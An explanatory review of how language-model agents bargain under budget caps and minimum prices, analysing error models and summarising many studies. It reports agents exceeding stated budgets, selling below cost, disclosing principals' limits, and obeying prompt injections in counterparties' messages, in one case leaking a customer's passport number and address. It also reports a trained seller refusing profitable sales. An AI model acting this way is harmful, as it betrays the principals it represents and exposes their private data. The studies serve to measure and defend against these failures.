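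But to apply a cap at ω, the program would have to get that value from an agent that has inspected the invention. If the same agent also works out the offer, one mistake can affect both. Suppose it values an invention worth 100 at 150. It will aim to offer 90, with a cap of 150. An error of +30 in the offer then raises the price to 120, which the cap allows, and the buyer loses 20. If the agent instead values the invention at 15, the cap is below the inventor's threshold of 20 and there can be no sale.

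Misreadings of this kind can be large. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The models got within about a factor of three on only 12 to 34% of the questions and missed by a factor of more than 100 on 30 to 63%. These were small and medium-sized open models answering questions that can only be estimated, so an agent with a full technical description of an invention may do better. All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. An agent with that bias would set the cap too high for cheap inventions, where the buyer most needs protection from overpaying.

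A buyer can guard against this by using both caps and applying the lower one. In the misreading above, a fixed cap of 60 would block the price of 120. Adding the fixed cap doesn't prevent any deals, because 60 is well above any inventor's outside option, but inventors do lose some overpayments.

A higher cap can also change the agent's behaviour, which the model doesn't include. The buyers' agents that Zhu and colleagues tested settled sooner when they had generous budgets, so raising the cap from 0.6 to 1 for the most valuable invention might increase the typical price as well as the maximum.

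Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which would block any contract that loses money for one party. A threshold at the outside option and a cap at the invention's value also prevent such contracts, but a truncating cap corrects a bad price, whereas a check would cancel the deal.

### Low offers made on purpose

The comparison so far assumes that the buyer's agent always aims for the target price. If the buyer knows that the inventor will accept anything above 20, it has a reason to aim lower. Suppose errors in the 100/20 sale go up to 10. The buyer should then aim for 30, because even its lowest possible offer will succeed. The sale always goes ahead, but the inventor gains 10 on average instead of 40.

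The best argument for the strict threshold is that the buyer can adjust to it. If the inventor refuses everything below 60, the buyer should aim for 70, and every offer will still succeed. When errors are small and the buyer can adjust its aim, the threshold affects the price but not the number of deals. Half the gains are lost when the buyer's agent keeps aiming for 60, because half of its offers then fail.

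Research on the ultimatum game supports refusing low offers, at least for sellers who trade repeatedly. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, showed that fair offers evolve if proposers can find out which deals a responder has accepted before. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that this can work even when finding out is costly, because responders who always refuse unfair offers become known as tough. An inventor who sells once has no such reputation, so to deter low offers, the inventor would have to let the buyer see the threshold before the buyer chooses its target.

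Current language models may not take advantage of a low threshold unless someone trains them to. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In one condition, the buyer knew the seller's lowest acceptable price, while the seller knew only a range containing the buyer's limit. The sellers got 62 to 68% of the gains, although standard theory predicts an advantage for the buyer. They tended to open above the buyer's limit, and the buyers made concessions instead of using what they knew. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the sellers' ignorance to the kind of commitment Schelling described.

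Training can make a buyer much tougher. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible as a buyer. In the same condition, training lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains. Even before training, this model had not shown the pattern that favoured sellers in the other five. A firm that makes many purchases has a strong incentive to train or instruct its agent this way, so an inventor shouldn't rely on the other side's restraint.

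To discourage low offers without losing half of the deals, the inventor can set the threshold at the target minus the largest possible error. With a target of 60 and errors of up to 10, the threshold would be 50. An honest agent aiming for 60 never offers less than 50, so no deal fails. A buyer looking for a bargain also does best by aiming for 60, because with a lower aim it would lose more from failed deals than it saved on price. When errors can reach 40, the threshold falls to the outside option of 20, and it should stay there for larger errors. With errors of 40 or more, a buyer with a cap of 100 gains nothing by aiming below 60, because it would lose as much from failed deals as it saved on price.

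This threshold preserves the same share of the gains as a threshold at the outside option. But the inventor has to know how large the errors are, and the buyer has an incentive to exaggerate them. If the inventor believes that errors go up to 30 when the true limit is 10, it will set the threshold at 30, and the buyer can aim for 40. The sealed hardware might help, because it can certify which program it is running, and the inventor could test that program beforehand.

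### A cap set low on purpose

The buyer can similarly try to use a low budget as a commitment, like Schelling's binding limits, but it then can't reach a deal with any inventor whose outside option exceeds that budget. Stephenson and colleagues don't specify the best budget, since it depends on α₀ and on how the values of inventions vary.

Under the model's assumptions and with no errors, the best such budget equals α₀. When α₀ is 0.2, even the inventor of the most valuable invention would accept 0.2, so the buyer loses no deals. The buyer's average gain rises from 0.200 to 0.333, while the inventor's falls from 0.200 to 0.067.

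Stephenson and colleagues answer that the inventor can show less of the invention. An inventor with an invention worth 1 would show only a third of it, which normally sells for 0.2, and gain another 0.133 by developing the rest alone. If every inventor with an invention worth more than a third does this, the buyer's average gain drops to 0.111, less than it would be with a generous budget. Together, the buyer and inventor also keep only 56% of the possible gains, because so much of the best inventions goes unsold.

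This response works only if the inventor can divide the invention and the inventor or its agent learns the budget in time. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the two sides could inspect the budget beforehand, or that the rules could require the buyer to reveal it inside the sealed environment. If the invention can't be divided, revealing the budget might help the buyer instead, because the inventor could only accept that amount or walk away.

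### How large a buffer the buyer should add

If the inventor keeps the strict threshold, the buyer can save some deals by aiming above the target. This is worthwhile only while errors are fairly small, and the best margin above the target depends on how large they are.

With a buffer of d, accepted offers exceed the target by between zero and E + d. A larger buffer adds deals at the top of that range, which is worthwhile as long as the buyer would still gain, on average over all inventions, from paying that much above the target. When θ is 0.6, the buyer gains 0.2 on average at the target price. The cap reduces the excess paid on valuable inventions, so the buyer can go up to about 0.254 above the target. The best buffer raises E + d to that figure, but it should never exceed E, because a buffer of E already prevents every refusal.

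| Largest error (E) | Best buffer | Joint gains kept | Buyer's gain without buffer | Buyer's gain with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 85% | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 63% | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 0.25 | Almost none | 51% | 0.046 | 0.046 |

Stephenson and colleagues found that a buffer isn't worthwhile when E is 2θ. In that case, the largest offers always reach the cap. The buyer then pays 0.6 for inventions worth 0.5 on average, so more of these deals increase its losses.

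The paper's claim that most of the gains survive therefore holds under the paper's own threshold if errors are small and the buyer chooses its buffer well. It fails for large errors, which are the claim's main focus. The buffer is also an inefficient way to save deals. At an error of 0.2, the buyer gains 0.058 with the best buffer, but it would gain about 0.18 under the same fixed cap if the inventor instead lowered its threshold to the outside option.

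### Trying again after a refusal

In the model, the buyer's agent makes one offer, and a refusal ends the negotiation. Gode and Sunder's random traders did well largely because they could keep naming new prices, and a sealed environment could easily allow repeated offers too. Under the strict threshold, each independent try has a 50% chance of success, so n tries close 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the deals. Two tries preserve 75% of the joint gains, and five preserve 97%.

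An offer that succeeds on the fifth try overpays by as much on average as one that succeeds on the first. Retries therefore multiply the buyer's average gain or loss, but with a fixed cap of 0.6 the buyer still breaks even at an error of 0.6. Unlimited tries double its gain from 0.056 to 0.111 when errors are 0.2, and double its loss from 0.025 to 0.050 when errors are 1.2.

Retries also make a low threshold riskier for the inventor. A buyer's agent could start at 20 and raise its offer by 1 each time until the inventor accepted, which would reveal the threshold almost exactly. *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014) simulated an ultimatum game in which players might get another round after a refusal. Responders evolved to demand more when the chance of another round was about 80% or higher, but the increase wasn't significant at 70% or lower. An inventor should likewise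 set a higher threshold if their agent can hear several offers instead of just one, unless the rules limit how the buyer can use the retries.

The best cap also depends on the number of tries. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer who needs one item by a deadline and can send agents to several sellers at once. The buyer chooses how many agents to send and a single price cap for all of them. In one example, the lowest prices sellers will accept average 1, the item is worth 1.4 to the buyer, and 20 sellers are available. A buyer with one agent should set the cap at about 1.04, for a 54% chance of a deal. The best plan is to send 13 agents with a cap of 0.65. Each agent then has a 16% chance of a deal, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 90%. Sending more agents can therefore replace a generous cap, although each one has a cost and the buyer may end up with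 more than one agreement to honour.

### When errors repeat themselves

These calculations assume that errors on different tries are independent. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) finds that the usual formula for how often a language model succeeds at least once in k tries at the same question, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, can be inaccurate, partly because some questions are harder than others. If an agent always offers too little for half of all inventions and never does for the other half, its success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after ten.

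Language models often repeat their mistakes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, repeatedly gave two small models the same problems. On one set of programming tasks, 77 to 78% of the failed answers produced the same wrong output as an earlier failure. On mathematics problems, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier one. When the models could see their previous answer, telling them what was wrong with it cut how often they repeated it from 63% to 36%. A buyer's agent should therefore at least be told that the inventor refused its last offer as too low, even though this also reveals something about the threshold.

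Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of the error in numerical estimates repeats. For the typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from the question and was shared by all of the model's answers to it. If payment errors follow a bell curve and nine-tenths of their variance is likewise fixed for each invention, a second try under the strict threshold would raise the share of successful sales from 50% to 57%. Five tries would raise it to about 65%. If the errors were independent, those shares would be 75% and 97%. The figures for a single try would not change, because repeated errors matter only when there is more than one try.

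The agent could average several private estimates and make one offer, instead of making several offers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers reduced the random part of its error in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. If errors were independent, four estimates would halve the typical error. Halving E from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the share of gains kept from 83% to 96% with a threshold at the outside option, but the share would stay at 50% with the strict threshold. However, when Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged 30 answers, the typical error fell by just 1.7%, because most of the error was common to all 30.

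Using a different model for each estimate helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more. Xu and Zhu show that assuming independence can be costly. In one of their simulated markets, sellers' lowest prices were strongly correlated, so if one seller refused, the others probably would too. A plan that ignored this correlation earned 0.042 instead of the predicted 0.519. A plan that allowed for it sent 4 agents instead of 14, gave them a higher cap and earned 0.169.

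Shared mistakes can also weaken the reject option. If both agents mistake an invention worth 100 for one worth 50, they will agree on a target price of 30. The inventor's agent will not reject an offer of 30, because it calculates its threshold from the same mistaken value. The inventor can avoid this by supplying the threshold as a number instead of letting the agent calculate it.

### Bias and complex inventions

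The model also assumes that errors average zero, because the principal can correct a consistent bias. This correction works if the bias is the same for every invention, but not if it varies unpredictably between inventions. Fortuna and Bertalanič's simple correction, based on questions with known answers, eliminated the models' overall bias but not the errors specific to each question.

An uncorrected bias does much more damage under the strict threshold. Suppose θ is 0.6, random errors go up to 0.2 and the buyer's agent also offers 0.1 too little every time. Only a quarter of its offers reach the target, so the pair keeps 25% of the gains. With a threshold at the outside option, it keeps 86%.

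Stephenson and colleagues warn that the total gains could fall substantially if errors are larger for complex inventions. Under the paper's own threshold, larger payment errors on complex inventions would not reduce the total, since half of the offers for every invention are already too low. With a threshold at the outside option, the effect depends on whether complex inventions are also more valuable. If complexity and value are unrelated, and half of the inventions have errors of up to 0.2 and the other half up to 0.6, the pair keeps 84% of the gains, about the same as with errors of 0.4 throughout. If errors instead grow in proportion to an invention's value and still average 0.4, the share falls to 75%, because failures are no longer concentrated among low-value inventions.

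## How language-model agents handle budgets and minimum prices

In the model by Stephenson and colleagues, the buyer's agent misses its target at random, too high as often as too low, and software keeps its payment within the cap. Researchers who test real language models usually use a weaker safeguard, writing the limit into the agent's instructions and seeing whether the agent obeys. Some agents don't, although the best models now very rarely break a stated limit. Losses within the limits are more persistent. They mostly run in one direction, and some grow with the cap, so they don't fit a model whose errors average zero.

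### Nine models, fifty products and five budgets

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed early test in 2025. They collected 100 real products (cars, electronics and homes) with their list prices, had GPT-4o estimate their wholesale costs, and drew 50 at random. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew the budget. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

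A Toyota Camry in the data had a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. The buyer's budget was one of five amounts: $32,394 (20% above the list price), $26,995 (the list price), $24,296 (halfway between the list price and the wholesale cost), $21,596 (the wholesale cost) or $17,277 (80% of the wholesale cost). The agents could talk for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o read the messages and judged what the current price was and whether the buyer had accepted it. The only safeguard against a bad deal was the agents' instructions, which told the buyer's agent not to exceed its budget "under any circumstances" and the seller's agent not to go below the wholesale cost.

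| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Went below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These averages cover all five budgets, but agents overspent only with the three budgets below the list price. The rates for those three were therefore two-thirds higher than in the table, at about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o3.

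With the smallest budget, no price could satisfy both sides' limits, so the agents should have walked away. A Camry sold for $20,000, for example, would have exceeded the buyer's budget and fallen below the seller's cost. Yet most models sold below cost more often with this budget than with others, and the rate reached almost 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below cost, which it never did at any other budget. Weaker buyers' agents also tended to keep haggling until the 30 rounds ran out, long after the seller had named a final price. Random errors would be about as likely at any budget, so these breaches look more like a reluctance to end a conversation without a deal.

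The table also makes models that rarely agree to a deal look better than they are, because its rates include failed negotiations as well as deals. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest rate of overspending, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget.

None of the nine models is current, and the two with the worst records were a 7-billion-parameter model and one from 2022. The breach rates are now mainly of historical interest for anyone using a leading model, though they may still be a fair warning about small or old models.

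### Obeying a number and working one out

GPT-4o-mini was the most obedient buyer in those tests, but it was the least reliable model in Liang and Xu's experiments a year later. When it bargained with a copy of itself, 36.2% of the negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side.

In the first test, a buyer's agent only had to compare a price with a number in its instructions. In the second, agents were told to reject any contract with a negative profit and had to work out for themselves which contracts those were. This was easy for the seller, since each unit cost 30 to make, but the buyer had to estimate how many units it could resell when demand was uncertain. Across all nine of Liang and Xu's models, buyers accepted losing contracts in 5.1% of negotiations and sellers in 1.4%. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods would bring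 in on average.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B accounted for nearly all of these failures. They were the only two models that don't reason in writing before they answer. Among the seven that do, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest failure rate, at 2.9%. Reasoning may explain the difference, but the two unreliable models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of model age. The strongest model from each of the three companies had no failures against copies of itself. When these three models negotiated with each other, Liang and Xu found only three losing contracts in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

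A cap set at the invention's value has the same weakness, because the agent can keep to it only if it gets the value right.

Agents also keep to a limit less reliably when it changes during a negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models that anyone can download, with their reasoning switched off or set low. In its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and private sales for a simulated principal. The two smallest Qwen models agreed to terms worse than the principal's limit in 26% and 13% of scenarios, and no other model did so in more than 6%. In some scenarios the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met the old limit but not the new one. A buyer who lowers a budget during the talks therefore can't assume that the agent will act on the new figure.

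### When the budget becomes the price

A buyer's agent can spend its whole budget without breaking any rule. With a budget 20% above the list price, it could pay $32,394 for the $26,995 Camry. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models sometimes paid more than the list price, usually when they had a large budget, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. The overpayments often came after the agent had revealed its budget.

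It isn't clear how firmly the instructions required agents to keep their budgets secret. The main text of *The Automated but Risky Game* shows a prompt that forbids revealing the budget "unless necessary". In the full prompt in the appendix, the ban covers only thoughts and strategy. An agent that followed the second version might not have treated its budget as secret.

SovereignNegotiation-Bench measures how often an agent tells the other side its principal's limit, separately from how often it breaks that limit. Disclosure was more common than breach for 16 of the 17 models. Disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80%. In one case, a Gemma model was negotiating a credit from an internet provider for a principal who would accept no less than $145. The agent proposed $165, but in the same sentence it threatened a formal complaint unless they could agree on something "at or above $145". The provider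 paid $145.

Liu scripted the other side to offer the agent's limit as soon as it learns it and then not move again, which makes it possible to measure how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit. A simple rule-based agent that Liu wrote captured on average 70% of the gains a faithful agent could get. When Liu added one sentence stating its limit, it captured nothing. Liu also added such a sentence to the first message of two language models. In scenarios where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had not already given the limit away, they lost about 30% of the possible gains because of it. They had less to lose than the rule-based agent because they were weaker bargainers.

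Real opponents may be gentler than this script. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agent that bought the broken folding bike had told the whole market it could spend up to $100. When Claude Opus 4.5 represented both sides, the seller's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65. But these agents represented colleagues in a friendly market, and a principal can't count on the same restraint elsewhere. Erdogan and colleagues found that two copies of the newer Grok 4.7 divided the gains very unevenly once each knew the other's figure.

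A large budget can also raise the price even when nobody reveals it, because buyers' agents with more to spend settle sooner. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the largest gap in average discount between budgets was nearly 9 percentage points.

Part of that gap follows from the budgets themselves. A buyer's agent that obeys a budget of $24,296 can only buy the Camry at a discount of at least 10%, while a budget at the list price requires no discount. A seller also has to lower the price to sell to a buyer whose budget is truly fixed, which is the effect Schelling described. Comparing a budget at the list price with one 20% higher would better isolate the agents' effort, because neither requires a discount. The gap of 9 points covers all five budgets, so it probably overstates the effect of agents bargaining less hard.

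### A bias that moves with the cap

In these cases the agent's error isn't scattered around the target. It pulls the price towards the cap. A simple way to describe this is

price = t + λ(c − t),

where t is the target price, c is the cap and λ is the fraction of the distance between them that the agent gives away. If λ is zero, the agent pays the target. If λ is 1, it pays the full cap, as it would if the seller learned the cap and refused to accept less.

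In the 100/20 sale, where the target is 60, a λ of a quarter gives a price of 70 with a cap of 100 and 65 with a cap of 80. If the agent instead made random errors of up to 20 around the target, no offer would exceed 80, so caps of 80 and 100 would have the same effect. With a pull, every increase in the cap raises the price of every deal, whereas a generous cap does no harm with centred errors until an error is large enough to reach it.

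The table adds a pull of a quarter to the model of the inventor and the buyer. The inventor's share θ is 0.6, and the inventor's agent refuses anything below the target price.

| Errors of the buyer's agent | Cap | Buyer's average gain | Joint gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.200 | 100% |
| Pull only | 0.6 | 0.125 | 100% |
| Pull only | 1 | 0.025 | 100% |
| Random, up to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.056 | 50% |
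| Random, up to 0.2, plus pull | 0.6 | 0.036 | 63% |

Raising the cap from 0.6 to 1 removes four-fifths of the buyer's gain when the agent has the pull toward the cap, but would change nothing for an agent without errors. The pull is strongest for poor inventions, because their target prices are furthest below the cap, and this is also where it does the most harm. With a cap of 0.6, the buyer overpays for any invention worth less than about 0.27.

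In the last two rows, a pull towards the cap works like the buffer a careful buyer might add on purpose. More deals go through, and the buyer and the inventor together keep 63% of the gains instead of half. But the inventor gets all of the improvement, and the buyer ends up worse off than with random errors alone.

If the pull is complete, the buyer pays 0.6 for every invention and loses 0.1 on average. That is twice the worst possible loss in the original model, where refusals prevented half of the bad purchases.

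A bias that depends on the cap is harder for a principal to correct than a constant one. The earlier calculations of the best cap for an agent that overpays assume a constant bias, so they give too high a cap for an agent whose bias varies with it. A buyer might do better to tell the agent a lower figure than the cap that outside software enforces. How much lower depends on λ. The tests show the direction of the pull, but nobody has yet measured its size, so the value of a quarter used here for λ is only an assumption.

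### What a weaker agent costs

An agent can also lose money without breaking its limits when the other side has a better agent. Zhu and colleagues compared seven pairings of models on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, the discount fell to 3.0% and the buyer paid about 2% more. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the discount rose to 17.4% and the seller received 14% less. The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's. Against the same GPT-3.5 opponent, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with at most 2.6 for changing the buyer's model.

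The 14% is a fall in the price received, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. The fall in profit would be much larger. If a product costs the seller 80% of its list price, as the Camry did, a discount of 6.1% leaves a margin of about 14% of the list price. A discount of 17.4% leaves less than 3%, so the seller loses about four-fifths of the profit. The mean payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate the dollar averages.

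Anthropic's market offers similar evidence from goods that people really owned. In runs that mixed Claude Opus 4.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Nobody lost money through having a weaker agent, because Opus represented everyone in the 186 deals that Anthropic carried out.

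Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as equally fair, and they also ranked the sets of purchases and sales they would have ended up with in each run. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. A principal who can't tell that an agent is losing money has no reason to lower the agent's cap or replace it with another agent.

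Instructions may not help much either. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Anthropic found that these agents paid no less when buying, and that they got higher prices when selling almost entirely because the participants had asked for more in the first place. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected bargaining results more than the instructions did.

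However, Liang and Xu found that one kind of instruction had a large effect. They told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as talks continued. Buyers got 40% of the gains when they were the more impatient side and 71% when the seller was. This doesn't conflict with the finding on private requests to bargain hard, because these rates were part of the game and both agents knew them. Together, the findings suggest that an agent responds more to a number it can use in its reasoning than to a tone it is told to adopt.

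The company that made a model can matter as much as how capable the model is. When Liang and Xu paired the leading models of three companies, Gemini 3 Pro captured 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max captured 27% as a seller, and GPT-5.2 was in between. The models' results against copies of themselves didn't predict this order, since Gemini 3 Pro had split the gains almost evenly in those games. If a buyer measures an agent's bias in negotiations with one opponent and corrects for it, the correction could therefore be wrong for the next opponent.

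Some of the costliest mistakes concern what the principal wants, which the 2025 model assumes the agents know. One participant in *Project Deal* ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already had. A budget cap can limit what an agent pays for an unwanted snowboard, but the agent can still buy one if the price is within the cap. In *Project Swap*, agents chatted with each person for about five minutes and then predicted which of two books that person would prefer. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that its book market fell short mainly because they knew too little about people's tastes.

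### Hidden instructions and hasty choices

The other side can also cause errors deliberately. Liu played every scenario with seven tactics, four of which changed only the wording of the other side's messages. A false deadline and an invented company policy had almost no effect on how often agents breached a duty to their principals. Commands hidden in the messages, or prompt injections, raised that rate by 16 points. The models followed them between 5% and 57% of the time. In one case, a Gemma model gave out a customer's passport number and home address in response to a supposed compliance check.

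An agent can be hard to pressure but easy to trick. These models mostly ignored claimed deadlines, which are a standard way to hurry human buyers. However, an agent can mistake a command in the other side's message for an instruction from its own side, while a person would not mistake a supplier's email for an order from their employer. Both kinds of limit still protect against bad prices if the agent can't alter them, but they don't stop it from revealing private data such as a passport number.

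Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested language models in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents look for restaurants and contractors. Some models sent their payments to a dishonest business when its messages contained hidden instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. All models tended to take the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer.

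An agent that takes the first acceptable offer never exceeds its budget, and the habit looks reasonable because any offer below the cap counts as acceptable. But the buyer misses any savings a second or third business would have offered. These agents treated the limit as a goal, as did the agents that settled early when they had large budgets.

### Limits are easier to teach than prices

Of the errors these agents make, breaking a stated limit has declined most clearly, and an experiment with a trained seller suggests why. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a seller's agent negotiate with three buyers' agents at once, each of which had a secret budget. The seller's agent knew its own cost and the public list price, and could send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer.

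Researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A sale at the list price scored 1, a sale at cost or a negotiation without a deal scored 0, and an offer or sale below cost scored −1. At first, the model went below cost in about a quarter of its negotiations. After 12 of the 72 rounds of training, the rate had fallen to about 0.5%, but the model still sold at barely more than cost. It took most of the remaining training to learn how to get a good price.

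The order makes sense because a price below cost is wrong whoever the buyer is, and the penalty is immediate, whereas to get a good price the seller has to discover which buyer can afford one. One product, a pushchair accessory, cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. Before training, the model talked to only one buyer and sold the item for $19.00. After training, it repeated the list price to all three buyers, saw which of them raised their bids, and sold the item for $32.50 to the one with the largest budget.

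| Seller | Offers or sales below cost | Deals closed | Share of the margin captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 83% | 70% |
| The same model before training | 14.8% | 36% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 0.0% | 68% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 0.4% | 65% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 36% | 16% |

The last column gives the average price in completed deals, as a share of the distance from cost to list price. GPT-5.1 never sold below its minimum price but still gave up most of the margin. It contacted nearly all of the buyers in each negotiation, but sold to the one with the largest budget only 38% of the time. A minimum price could not have corrected this poor judgement. The perfect scores are also uncertain. Each model played 256 negotiations, so a record without any breach is compatible with a true breach rate of about 1%, which a firm with thousands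 of suppliers would notice.

There is less evidence of progress in keeping these limits secret. Among the Qwen3.5 models in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter model disclosed its principal's limit in 44% of scenarios and the 35-billion-parameter model in 52%. The larger Gemma 4 models disclosed the limit less often than the smallest one, but neither family showed a statistically significant trend with size. Liu didn't test the leading commercial models, which may well disclose limits less often.

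Training can also teach a seller agent to refuse profitable sales. In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the trained seller five buyers with more varied budgets and bargaining styles. It captured 77% of the margin when it made a sale, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but it closed only 71% of its negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. Over all negotiations, the seller's principal still gets more from the trained agent, an average of 54% of the margin against 40%. But about a quarter of the sales that GPT-5.1 would have made are lost, because the trained agent refuses prices that are well above its cost. It learned this high acceptance threshold without being instructed to, because the score counted only the seller's gain.

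## Limits enforced by software outside the agent

Training can make an agent much less likely to break a limit, but the agent still decides each time whether to obey. An instruction such as "never pay more than 100" is text that the agent reads along with everything else, including the seller's messages. Software outside the agent can enforce the limit by checking what the agent does. If the agent in the 100/20 sale agrees to pay 120 despite its instruction, an enforced cap of 100 still stops the deal or the payment, whatever the agent's reasons were.

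A limit enforced by outside software works only if the agent cannot change it and every binding deal must go through the software's check. A payment card can decline a charge, but if the agent has already accepted the price by email, the seller may still have a claim for the money. Checking the agreement before it becomes binding avoids that problem. A check on the payment comes later, but it also catches a seller who charges more than the agreed price.

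### A check on each acceptance

Erdogan and colleagues built a check on agreements into their bargaining experiment of November 2026. Two copies of the same model, one as buyer and one as seller, took turns naming a price for a single good. Each knew its own value or cost and knew that both figures came from a range of 20 to 100. The researchers used 15 pairs of figures, each leaving room for a profitable deal, and let each side start in turn. A negotiation lasted at most two, four or six messages, and in the last one the model could only accept or refuse.

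Each of the ten models played 90 negotiations at each of three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agents learned nothing about each other's figures. At the middle level, they learned that some price would suit both, and at the highest level they saw both figures.

Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have lost it money in 8 of 90 negotiations at the lowest level (8.9%), 5 of 90 at the middle level (5.6%) and none of 90 at the highest. The software blocked all 13 attempts. The difference between 8 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 8 and 5 easily could be. The true rate at the highest level could still be about 3%, because 90 negotiations are too few to rule that out.

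The agent only had to compare the price with its own figure, and in 11 of the 13 cases its written explanation recommended refusing. The answer format may partly explain these mistakes, because it required the model to give its decision before writing out the arithmetic. Erdogan and colleagues also ran every model at low reasoning effort, so the same model might make fewer of these mistakes at a higher setting.

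In one case, the good cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, the seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted. In its private explanation, the buyer calculated that it would lose 13.6 on the deal and ended with "reject instead". The software blocked the deal, and both sides got nothing.

The block saved the buyer 13.6 and cost the seller a gain of 20. Any price between 35 and 41.4 would have been better for both than no deal. However, the negotiation had reached its limit of four messages, so a correct refusal would also have ended it. A truncating check could have cut the price to 41.4, which would have given the seller 6.4 and left the buyer no worse off. But the seller had asked for 55, so the software would have needed the seller's consent to the lower price. A simpler remedy would be to tell the buyer's agent about its mistake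 and give it another turn.

### A rule for the whole marketplace

A marketplace can apply limits to everyone who trades there. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. The rules invalidated any bid above the buyer's value and any ask below the seller's cost. Gode and Sunder's constrained traders traded under the same limits.

The experimenters could enforce this rule because they had assigned the values and costs. Gjerstad and Shachat pointed out that the operator of a real marketplace doesn't know what a good is worth to a buyer. Principals would have to register their limits with the operator and trust it to keep them secret.

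### What happens when both sides see the limits

As with Grok 4.7, showing GPT-5.1 agents each other's exact figures produced more deals but less even ones. With four messages, they reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only that one was possible, and 93% of the time when they saw both figures. Their average balance score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, equivalent to going from a 70/30 split to about 94/6.

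The side that made the first offer usually gained, especially in short negotiations. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers that went first got 69% of the gains at the middle level of information and 97% when they had access to the buyer's value. In the 100/20 sale, those shares would mean prices of 75 and 98. When the buyer went first, the seller's share fell from 27% to 0.4%, which would lower the price in the same sale from 42 to just above 20.

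A buyer therefore has most reason to hide a cap from a seller who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Erdogan and colleagues also tested negotiations in which only the seller saw both figures. With two messages, sellers who made the offer gained more than at the middle level of information with all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, sellers gained nothing from the extra knowledge with nine of the ten models. The buyers in this test also knew less than at the middle level, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seller's knowledge.

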